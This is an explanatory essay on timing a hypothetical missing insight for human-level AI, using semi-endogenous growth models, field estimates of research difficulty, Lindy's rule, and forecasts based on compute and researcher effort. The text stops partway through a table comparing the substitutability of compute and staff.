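# Timing a Missing AI Insight by Research Effort

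## The missing insight and the growth model used to time it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical computer system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can do. The most capable current systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly on text. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal connections. Researchers disagree about whether larger models of this kind, with more data and computing power, will reach human level. Some think they won't, because reaching it requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

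A missing insight is an undiscovered idea, on the scale of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) or the transformer (the network design used in today's language models), without which nobody could build human-level AI. Small improvements in technique don't count, however useful they are. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rough list of the landmarks on the way to current systems: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Even people who agree that an insight is missing can disagree about how big it is. According to Alexander, the well-known sceptic Yann LeCun expects that the first human-level systems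 may use deep learning but won't be language models, while another, Gary Marcus, expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

If an insight is missing, forecasting when it will arrive requires a clock, the quantity against which a forecaster measures the chance of discovery. A clock based on calendar years treats a year in which fifty people work on a problem the same as a year in which fifty thousand do, though the difference probably matters. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, bases a theory of growth on the number of researchers. Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that more researchers make more ideas, just as more car workers make more cars. Other forecasters would rather count the computing power available for experiments, and some doubt that any clock can time an idea nobody can describe.

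Alexander's dates loosely fit the view that effort matters. Some forty years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning, and only seven separate deep learning from the transformer, in a period when the field grew enormously. The shrinking gaps are weak evidence, though, because a list made today will include many recent steps, some of which may look minor in thirty years. Progress could also slow, because if researchers pick the easy ideas first, each new one should take more work than the last. Alexander says in an aside that fields tend to gain researchers as their ideas get harder, and he thinks the two effects usually come close to cancelling. In AI he expects the growth in researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty, but he offers no calculation. Whether the effects cancel depends on how fast effort grows and how fast difficulty grows with it, and growth economists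 have an equation that relates the two.

### Jones's equation

The equation came out of a quarrel about national economies. In the growth models that economists favoured around 1990, the growth rate of productivity was proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research staff for good would double its growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Its core is an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and from the level that technology has already reached:

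dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is research effort in a given year, and for now we can think of it as a headcount. δ is a constant that only sets the units. The exponent λ determines how progress changes when more people do research at the same time, and the exponent φ determines how past discoveries affect present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, earlier discoveries have used up the easier finds, so each further unit of progress takes more research effort.

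For AI, A might be the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, A has doubled. People who study technology mostly talk about progress of this sort in percentages, so it helps to divide both sides of the equation by A:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

The left side is now the growth rate of technology. In his 2021 survey, Jones says he switches between the two forms in his own papers. The version with β is handier for forecasting because β, the difficulty exponent, directly measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as the technology level rises. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call it the Jones law of motion and note that economists first applied it to whole economies and have since applied it to single technologies such as computing hardware and crops.

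The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much faster a field progresses when it adds researchers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, its technology improves by 10% a year, and its staff doubles overnight to 200. With λ = 1, the pace also doubles, to 20%. With λ = 0.5, it rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, to about 14%, because many of the newcomers repeat each other's work or chase the same result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, even a tenfold increase in staff would speed the field up only about threefold. The value of λ is unsettled. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns, but some economists have allowed for λ above 1, reasoning that researchers in a larger community learn from one another.

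If the technology level doubles while the number of researchers stays at 100, growth falls from 10% a year to 5% with β = 1. With β = 3 it falls to 1.25%, because it is divided by 2^3 = 8, and with β = 0.2 it falls only to 8.7%. If λ = 1, getting back to 10% a year requires 200 researchers with β = 1, 800 with β = 3 and 115 with β = 0.2.

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that each new idea takes more effort, or only that a steady percentage growth rate does. In What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the innovation researcher Matt Clancy illustrates the difference with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. That is 10% growth when the world has ten recipes and 1% when it has a hundred, although a new recipe is no harder to invent. This is the case β = 1. When β is below 1, past discoveries make each absolute step easier, even while percentage growth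 gets harder to sustain. When β is above 1, the absolute steps themselves get harder.

### Cumulative effort

The equation gives a speed. A forecaster wants to know how far the field will have come after a certain amount of work, and for that the speed has to become a distance, by integration. Multiply both sides of the growth equation by A^β and by dt, which collects everything about technology on the left and everything about effort on the right:

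A^(β−1) dA = δ · L^λ dt

Now add up both sides from a start date, 0, to a later date, T. For any β other than zero the result is

A(T)^β = A(0)^β + β · δ · E, where E = ∫ L^λ dt

E is the cumulative research effort since the start date, adjusted for duplication. If λ = 1, E is the total number of researcher-years. When β is positive and enough effort has accumulated that the starting technology level hardly matters, the formula simplifies to A ∝ E^(1/β), where A is the technology level.

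In this result, time matters only through how fast effort accumulates. Two fields that start at the same technology level and have the same δ and β will reach the same later level after the same cumulative effort, even if one takes a century and the other a decade. This formalizes the hunch that progress should be timed by research effort rather than by years.

Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before. For example, if A(0) = 1, δ = 1 and β = 2, reaching A = 2 takes 1.5 units of cumulative effort, going on to A = 4 takes 6 more, and reaching A = 8 takes another 24. With β = 1, the effort doubles each time. With β = 0, the integral takes a different form, in which every doubling takes the same effort and a constant research staff can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Jones was arguing against this older theory.

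With any positive β, a constant staff cannot do it. It adds the same amount to E every year, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total, and so the growth rate of A sinks towards zero. Steady growth needs growing effort, and this is the central claim of semi-endogenous growth theory. How much growing effort follows in two lines. If L grows at a constant rate g_L, then L^λ grows at λ · g_L, and after a while E grows at that rate too. Since A goes as E^(1/β), it grows at

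g_A = (λ/β) · g_L = r · g_L

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If research effort grows by 10% a year and r is 0.5, technology improves by 5% a year. In steady growth, cumulative researcher-years also rise at g_L, so a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years goes with an r% rise in the technology level. For the growth rate to stay constant while A doubles, yearly research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r).

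Erdil and colleagues point out that in steady growth r equals output growth divided by input growth, so one can compute it without knowing λ or β separately. This is useful for a forecaster who expects past trends to continue. It is much less useful for estimating what a sudden crash programme would achieve, because that depends on the split between duplication and difficulty, which cannot be worked out from the ratio.

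In the theory, an economy's researchers can't outnumber its population, so growth in research effort, and therefore in technology, depends on population growth in the very long run. But growth can come largely from elsewhere for a long time before then. In his 2021 survey, Jones attributes around 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth and more than 80% to other sources, including better education and a rising share of people in research. Research effort in a single field has even more room to outpace population growth, since the field can draw people and money from all the others for decades.

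### How hard progress gets, field by field

The size of β can only be estimated from data. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It uses long data series on computer chips, farming, medicine, company performance and the US economy to test whether a constant amount of research can sustain constant exponential growth, that is, whether β is zero.

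Research effort is hard to count because research budgets pay for machines and materials as well as people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper edition of the same article, divide research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure partly adjusts for quality, because a field that expands by hiring less able people pays them less, so they add less to the total. Without the division, progress per dollar would seem to fall even if β were zero, because research spending rises with general prosperity.

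Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. The measure of technology for the US economy is total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because total factor productivity growth slowed by less than a factor of two. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep its growth rate.

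Chips show the same pattern with better data. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year, and the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold by 2014. That factor depends heavily on whose research one counts. It is 8 with a narrow definition of chip research, 26 with a broad one, and 347 for Intel alone, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

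Bloom and colleagues estimate β from falling research productivity by setting λ = 1. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(−β), so β is the yearly rate at which research productivity falls divided by the yearly growth rate of technology. For chips that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The values here are from the 2017 edition. Each crop has two versions, which differ in how much farm research they include. The last column is 1 divided by β.

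| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.4 or none |
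| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In the chip row, research productivity fell faster than in the economy as a whole, yet β is seventeen times smaller because chip technology advanced much further. Chip density grew by 35% a year, against roughly 1.5% for the economy's productivity. Each doubling of density made the next only slightly harder, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings, and its research effort grew fast enough to sustain that pace. A steep fall in output per researcher is therefore a poor guide to β. It may mean that the field is running out of ideas, or that people are investing heavily in a field that rewards them well.

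A forecast for AI that borrows its β from another field depends heavily on which field it is. At β = 0.2, each doubling of the technology level takes 15% more effort than the last. At 3.4 it takes more than ten times as much, and at 7.2 nearly 150 times. Forecasters who model AI on the chip industry and on corn would therefore reach very different results, which is why researchers have tried to estimate the exponents for AI itself. Productivity also doesn't fall steadily in every field. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it became less so, and Bloom and colleagues take this as a hint that ideas can get easier to find at first in some areas. Ideas in a young line of research may still be getting easier to find.

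Despite the evidence on duplication, Bloom and colleagues set λ = 1. They argue that the wage adjustment already covers part of the problem, that a gradual expansion should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and that there is no agreement on a better number. A lower λ would reduce both the fall in research productivity and β, but in their judgement not by enough to overturn the finding. They rerun the main results with λ = 3/4 as a check.

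A deeper difficulty is finding the research that belongs to a given advance. Erdil and colleagues quote researchers who wanted to include the price of light in their study because it has a long historical series. They gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower the price, and they could not say which research to count. Erdil and colleagues add that in many real cases no measure of effort improves the equation's fit to the data by a statistically significant margin. That doesn't show that effort is irrelevant, because effort and technology often both rise smoothly, which makes it hard to tell which causes which. Critics have also attacked the output measures, though Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, finds considerable consensus on what the data show.

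### From smooth progress to a single discovery

The growth equation is hard to apply to a missing insight because A rises gradually, with no individual discoveries. In this literature, "ideas" are a unit of account. Bloom and colleagues define them so that a constant flow of new ideas yields constant exponential growth, which makes an idea whatever raises productivity by a given percentage. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would have asked about exponential growth rather than ideas. Their 41-fold fall in research productivity is an average over a great many improvements, nearly all of them minor, so it is not evidence that the next breakthrough like the transformer will take 41 times as many researchers as some earlier one did.

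Jones's survey shows how to put discrete steps back into the model. One can picture technology as a ladder on which every rung raises productivity by the same percentage, and the equation then gives the rate at which researchers climb. If each rung doubles A and β is 1, each rung takes twice the effort of the one below. But the model doesn't specify which rung is the missing insight. It could be the next one or a hundred rungs up, or it could be off the ladder if human-level AI needs something that no efficiency measure has been tracking.

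Computer chess illustrates the problem. Erdil and colleagues plot the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency rises as the program needs less computation to play at the same strength. It rose with small fluctuations until 2020, then jumped when the developers introduced neural networks. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted the jump. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random elements to the equation, including one for sudden jumps. The revised equation can describe a jump after it happens, but it treats the date of the next one as a matter of chance.

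To turn λ, β and L into a date for the insight, a forecaster has to add an assumption that Jones's model doesn't contain, about how the technology level or the effort behind it affects the chance of a breakthrough. One possible assumption is that the insight comes within reach once A passes some threshold. β then matters a great deal, because it determines how much more effort it will take to reach the threshold. Another is that every researcher-year has the same small chance of producing the insight, in which case β drops out of the forecast.

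## Measuring the wait in calendar years

A forecaster can also ignore research effort and assume that the insight has some chance of arriving in each calendar year, however many people are looking for it. In many fields, progress has kept roughly the same pace while the number of researchers multiplied. In such a field, a forecast based on calendar years may predict the next advance about as well as one based on the number of researchers.

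Alexander made a version of this case in 2018 in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a response to the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues had measured. He argued that anyone should have expected steady progress from an exponentially growing staff. If ten psychologists in the field's first generation found ten ideas that each deserve a page in an introductory textbook, proportional output would require today's roughly 100,000 experimental psychologists to find 100,000 such ideas per generation, which nobody expects. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. These rough examples make it hard to believe that output rises in proportion to staff, but they are not evidence that staff makes no difference, because nobody knows how fast these fields would have moved if their staff had not grown.

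Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure how fast knowledge grows, using 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. Their index is the amount by which the structure of the citation network reduces uncertainty, in the information-theory sense. By this index, knowledge grew almost linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. The rate differed between disciplines and sometimes changed abruptly, often around a major breakthrough. As a separate check, they collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from formulation to proof. They suggest that breakthroughs may come at steadier intervals than people had assumed.

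The index is new and, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, not yet widely accepted. The conjectures are closer to what a forecaster needs, but a list of proved conjectures leaves out the ones still open. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers both, with 60 resolved conjectures and 84 open ones. A constant 1% chance of proof per year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted most of the data reasonably well, even though the world's population, the paper's stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew by nearly 2% a year. This fit is only weak evidence for measuring the wait in calendar years rather than research effort, because the number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year. If each conjecture got about the same attention throughout, measuring by effort would also give a steady 1%. Hisano and Sornette also warn that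 population growth hides the true distribution and that other curves fit about equally well.

### Lindy's rule

Hisano and Sornette estimated a yearly rate from 144 cases. Someone forecasting the missing insight has only a handful of past breakthroughs to work from, and perhaps only one of the right size. Forecasters with so little data often use Lindy's rule, which says that something awaited for N years has an even chance of taking at least N more.

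The full rule follows from Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). The chance of m more failures in a row is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This works for coin tosses, but a stretch of time doesn't come divided into attempts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If an attempt is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If an attempt is a year, it is 11/21, or 52%. Their solution is to divide time ever more finely. With k attempts a year, N years of waiting so far and t years to come, the chance is (kN + 1)/(kN + kt + 1). As k grows, this approaches

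P(no insight in the next t years) = N/(N + t)

Setting the right side to 1/2 gives the median wait, t = N. Setting it to 3/4 gives the 25th percentile, t = N/3, and setting it to 1/4 gives the 75th, t = 3N. The average wait is infinite because the distribution has such a long tail. Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, also starts from the rule of succession and can use calendar years as his trials.

The hazard rate, the chance per year that the insight arrives if it hasn't arrived yet, is 1 divided by the number of years waited. It is 11% a year after nine years and half that after eighteen. It falls because the forecaster starts without knowing the true rate, and each year without the insight is a reason to think that rate is low. The insight itself doesn't become harder to find during the wait.

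If the yearly chance of a solution were known and constant, the time already waited would not affect the forecast. The P versus NP problem, an open question in computer science, dates from 1971. Given that it was still open in 2012, a constant 1% a year gives an 11% chance of a solution by 2024, while Lindy's rule gives 23%. Hisano and Sornette's figure was 41%, which is about what 1% a year gives over all 53 years from 1971 to 2024. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

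Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. The formula in effect counts one imaginary success, which makes very low rates unlikely from the start. People who think the missing insight is very hard to find believe they have good reason to expect a long wait.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that a popular argument for Lindy's rule predicts nothing once the observer knows how long the wait has lasted. The argument is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or the second half of the wait. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a twelve-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet the physicist J. Richard Gott, who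 had made the argument famous, $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Caves does think that Lindy's rule is the best available when nobody can identify a time scale for the process. Alexander takes nearly the same view in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He treats the rule as a default for true ignorance, but prefers to understand the process where possible. Nobody knows a natural life span for an undiscovered idea, so the dogs are not a close analogy. But forecasters do know that AI research has grown very fast.

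### Alexander's forecast

Alexander used Lindy's rule to answer people who say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. When he wrote on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. He argued that people who think AGI needs another advance should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within about three years if it must be as big as the transformer, or about five if it must be as big as deep learning. People who think language models will be enough expect to wait roughly as long, so believing in a missing insight would not be a reason to dismiss the risk.

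| Size of the advance | Last one | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander does not share the assumption behind the last row. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. For someone who rejects that premise, the 25% point is twenty years away and his conclusion no longer follows. Even in the first row, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

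Each row also depends on a single past event. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for several events raises N/(N + t) to the power of the number of events, with N counted from the earliest. If deep learning and the transformer count as two advances of the same kind, the median wait is about seven years and the 25th percentile is two and a half. If the multi-layer perceptron counts too, the median is fifteen years and the 25th percentile is six. Alexander's early dates still fit these estimates fairly well, but his medians fit less well.

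A more serious gap is that the next advance as big as the transformer may not be the missing one and could leave AI short of human level. If each such advance has an even chance of being the missing one, the rate of finding it halves, and the chance of still waiting after t years becomes N/(N + t/2). For a transformer-sized insight, the 25th percentile of the wait then moves from three years to six, and the median from nine to eighteen.

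### Why the gaps between insights might stay equal

Alexander's view that new researchers usually make up for harder problems follows from the growth model if effort grows at a constant rate and major insights are evenly spaced on the technology ladder. Suppose that one comes each time the technology level A doubles. A grows at (λ/β) · g_L, so a doubling takes

τ = β · ln 2 / (λ · g_L)

years. In that time yearly effort, adjusted for duplication, rises by a factor of e^(λ · g_L · τ), which is 2^β. This is also the factor by which the effort needed for the next doubling has risen, and so the gap stays the same. If effort grows by 10% a year and r is 0.5, every gap is about 14 years. Counting years and counting effort then give the same forecast.

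The gap depends on how fast research effort grows. It falls to 7 years if effort grows 20% a year and rises to 28 if effort grows 5% a year. The result also assumes that difficulty rises. If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing the insight, the gaps would shrink as the field grew.

For AI, Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than Lindy's rule suggests, and regards the rule as a useful upper bound. He argues that no other science has gained people so quickly, and that growth will be faster still once AI systems can contribute. If difficulty rises as in the growth model, rapid growth alone doesn't support his conclusion, because the field was already growing fast during the nine years since the transformer. If effort keeps growing at the same rate, the next gap will be as long as the last one. The gap will shrink only if growth speeds up, as it might if AI systems did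 much of the research. Without rising difficulty, steady growth would be enough to shorten the wait, and a forecaster could apply Lindy's rule to accumulated effort instead of years. But if growth slows, for instance because budgets can't keep rising, a forecast in calendar years will be too short.

More researchers also help only if they are looking for the insight. Alexander himself thinks that the leading AI companies won't risk new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. In that case, much of the growth in staff does little for the search. If progress stalls, he expects the companies to change course within months by trying proposals they already have. This is plausible if the missing insight is among those proposals, but if nobody has had the idea yet, the serious search would only be starting then.

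### Work that more people can't speed up

Another reason to count years is that some research has to happen in sequence. New researchers need training, and a team has to understand one result before it can design the next experiment. Whole fields can also depend on sequence. A reader's comment under *Is Science Slowing Down?* gives the example of Newton, whose mechanics drew on Ptolemy, Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo, and on the mathematics of Descartes and Viète. More astronomers might have reached it sooner, but they could not have done all the steps at once. A bigger field may even slow some steps. Kang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a very large literature can hinder new ideas.

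The growth model can partly account for this with a duplication exponent λ below 1, but the appropriate λ can fall as the number of researchers grows. Suppose an insight takes three years of sequential work, plus 60 researcher-years that people can divide among themselves. Ten researchers need nine years, 60 need four, and 600 need 3.1. Progress speeds up as if λ were about 0.45 between ten and 60 researchers, but only 0.11 between 60 and 600, because hardly anything is left to divide. With a constant λ of 0.45, the last tenfold expansion would have made the work almost three times as fast. A λ estimated from gradual growth can therefore badly overstate what a sudden, very large expansion would achieve.

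The transformer came seven years after modern deep learning, so the steps between them that had to happen in order took at most seven years. Serial work alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a wait of several decades for a missing AI insight, unless that insight depends on several others that have to come first. Some of the serial work may also get faster. Faster computers can shorten an experiment that extra staff can't, and an AI system that does research wouldn't need years of graduate training.

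### From the insight to a working system

Someone would still have to turn the insight into a human-level system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks the delay would be shorter next time, because most of those years were spent scaling up and the computing power now exists. He argues that if somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

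The multi-layer perceptron is a good precedent. The long wait between it and modern deep learning was partly due to slow computers, and that part of the delay would be much shorter today. A similarly shorter wait is plausible for any new kind of neural network that runs well on existing chips, but less plausible for a method that needs a different kind of computation, as some combinations of deep learning with something else might.

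Alexander's own list of landmarks is a reason to doubt that hardware was the only thing missing between 2017 and 2022. Researchers had to discover training on human feedback and reasoning at length before they could get the most out of the transformer, and a new paradigm could also need follow-up ideas. Another five-year delay would move the 25% date for a system built on a transformer-sized insight from 2029 to 2034, and the median from 2035 to 2040. A one-year delay would move them to 2030 and 2036.

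## Measuring the wait in compute and money

Testing an idea about neural networks usually means training one, which takes computing power, or compute. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. If a laboratory has a thousand untested ideas and enough compute to try ten, hiring more researchers will mostly add untested ideas. People who see AI research this way would measure the wait for the missing insight by the compute available for experiments, or by the money that pays for it.

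The companies' budgets give this view some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. The companies evidently expect to learn a lot from experiments, but these figures don't show how many experiments were meant to find something new and how many were meant to tune a method that already worked.

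### Davidson's compute trials

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson measured the wait this way to forecast AGI. His framework treats research input as a series of trials that could have produced AGI but didn't, and the estimated chance of success per trial falls with each failure. For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast.

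Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in compute, so every doubling of compute contains the same number of trials. The forecast therefore differs from one based on calendar years only when compute growth speeds up or slows down.

Davidson derives his starting chance for compute from his estimate for researcher-years. His central guess is that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year of serious research, which in his model means an even chance within about 300 years. US research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year, and 300 years at that rate is 18 doublings of accumulated researcher-years. To convert these into compute, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled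 about once in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute, which puts the even chance at about 91 doublings of compute.

He starts the count in 1956 with the compute that one dollar would buy. By 2020 the largest training run was that of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, at about $4.6 million, and compute had become 100 billion times cheaper. Together that makes 59 doublings. For 2036 he assumed that compute would be another 100 times cheaper, and he made two guesses about spending. If the largest run costs $100 million, there are 11 more doublings, and if it costs $100 billion there are 21. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then roughly

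11 / (91 + 59 + 11) = 7%, or 21 / (91 + 59 + 21) = 12%

Davidson's own table has 7% and 13%. The calculation applies Lindy's rule after adding 91 imaginary doublings to the 59 real ones, because he thought AGI would be hard to build even without counting past failures as evidence.

After allowing for other starting guesses and exchange rates, he estimated a chance of about 10% with this method, compared with 4% from counting calendar years and 8% from counting researcher-years. The compute estimate is higher mainly because compute was growing so fast.

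The probability rises to 15% when Davidson adds three estimates based on biology and gives all four methods equal weight. One assumes an even chance of AGI once a training run matches the computation in a human brain over its first 30 years, about 10^24 FLOP, and gives 12%. Another sets the even chance at 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, and gives about 18%. A third spreads the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, leaves some for higher amounts, and gives 22%.

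The estimates of 18% and 22% are based only on research from 10^21 FLOP onward, enough to run a brain for two weeks, so they leave out nearly all the failures since 1956. Much of the rise from 10% to 15% comes from this choice of starting point, which one could also make when measuring effort in years or researchers.

### Davidson's spending guesses and what followed

Davidson considered his $100 million guess conservative, and the largest runs probably passed it about thirteen years earlier than he guessed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows fourfold a year and hardware gets cheaper at the rate Davidson assumed, the cost of the largest run triples every year. It would have risen from $4.6 million in 2020 to $100 million in 2023, and would reach $100 billion around 2029. These figures are inferred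 from the trend because there is little public data on training compute since 2024.

Without the conservative guess, Davidson's average probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 15% to 20%, but the compute used since 2020 has not produced AGI. If compute kept doubling twice a year until 2026, that adds 12 doublings without AGI. If it continues at that pace, his method without the biological estimates gives an 11% chance of AGI over the next ten years. If spending stops rising and only cheaper hardware adds compute, there would be about four doublings in ten years and the chance would be 2.5%.

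For a single missing insight, Lindy's rule is similarly sensitive to how fast compute grows. At two doublings a year, compute has doubled 18 times since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of another insight of that size within 6 more doublings and a 50% chance within 18. If compute keeps growing at this pace, those doublings will take three and nine years, as in Alexander's forecast. If growth comes only from cheaper hardware, they will take about 14 and 43 years.

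### Counting advances per unit of compute

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Estimating Idea Production* with Anson Ho, used a similar measure in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu, explaining Erdil's reasoning, counted the major capabilities AI had gained over the previous ten years. Systems learned to play complex games such as Go, then to use language fluently, and then to reason abstractly and write code. Training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in the same period, so there was roughly one advance for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years.

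He suggested that matching people at remote work might take several more advances, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and sound as well as people do. But he thought only three or four orders of magnitude of growth remained before AI would absorb a sizeable share of world output, and three more advances at the old rate would require nine orders of magnitude.

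The table shows what this implies if compute grows tenfold a year for 3.5 orders of magnitude, then only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. At Davidson's assumed rate, that later growth is one order of magnitude every eight years.

| Advances still needed | Wait if growth continues | Wait if growth slows after 3.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 3 years |
| Two | 6 years | about 24 years |
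| Three | 9 years | about 48 years |

Under this argument, the wait is short if exactly one insight is missing, because the compute for one more advance is still within reach. The wait runs to decades only if two or more are missing. AI agents have improved a great deal since April 2025, so some items on Besiroglu's list may now need less than a full advance.

The count rests on three events, and grouping them differently would change it. Compute grew throughout the decade, so "one every three years" fits the record as well as "one every three orders of magnitude". Forecasts based on the two rates will differ only after growth slows, which hasn't happened yet.

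Patel objected that some advances needed very little compute. Training a language model to hold a conversation added about 1% to the compute used, and training it to reason also took only a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seems to need little compute only because of what researchers had already built, and that it would have looked insurmountable in 2015. If he is right, a missing insight could be simple and still have to wait for larger models. Patel's examples also fit the view that the large models already exist and somebody only has to think of the right way to train them.

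Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, instead bases his own date, around 2045, on extrapolating the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He estimates that AI revenue would have to reach about $20 trillion a year for AI to take over all remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would get there in seven or eight years, but he expects growth to slow. His median is about 20 years, with a 30% chance of ten or fewer.

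As evidence of a slowdown, he noted that Nvidia had steadily added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter since early 2023. Revenue helps pay for experiments, but it measures how much AI people buy, so it is a poor guide to when someone will have a missing idea.

### Researchers and compute in one equation

A laboratory needs both people and machines, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both into Jones's equation:

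dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A, φ and λ mean the same as before, and θ is a constant. K is the compute available for research, L is now only the human staff, and F combines them into a single quantity of research effort:

F(K, L) = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters relative to staff. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce input limits output. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

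The table shows research effort if compute and staff both start at 1 with equal weights, and compute then grows 100-fold while staff only doubles. It also shows how much a further doubling of either input would add.

| Substitution | Research effort | Gain from doubling staff again | Gain from doubling compute again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 33 times | 11% | 86% |
| Middle (σ = 1) | 14 times | 41% | 41% |
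| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 3.9 times | 96% | 1% |

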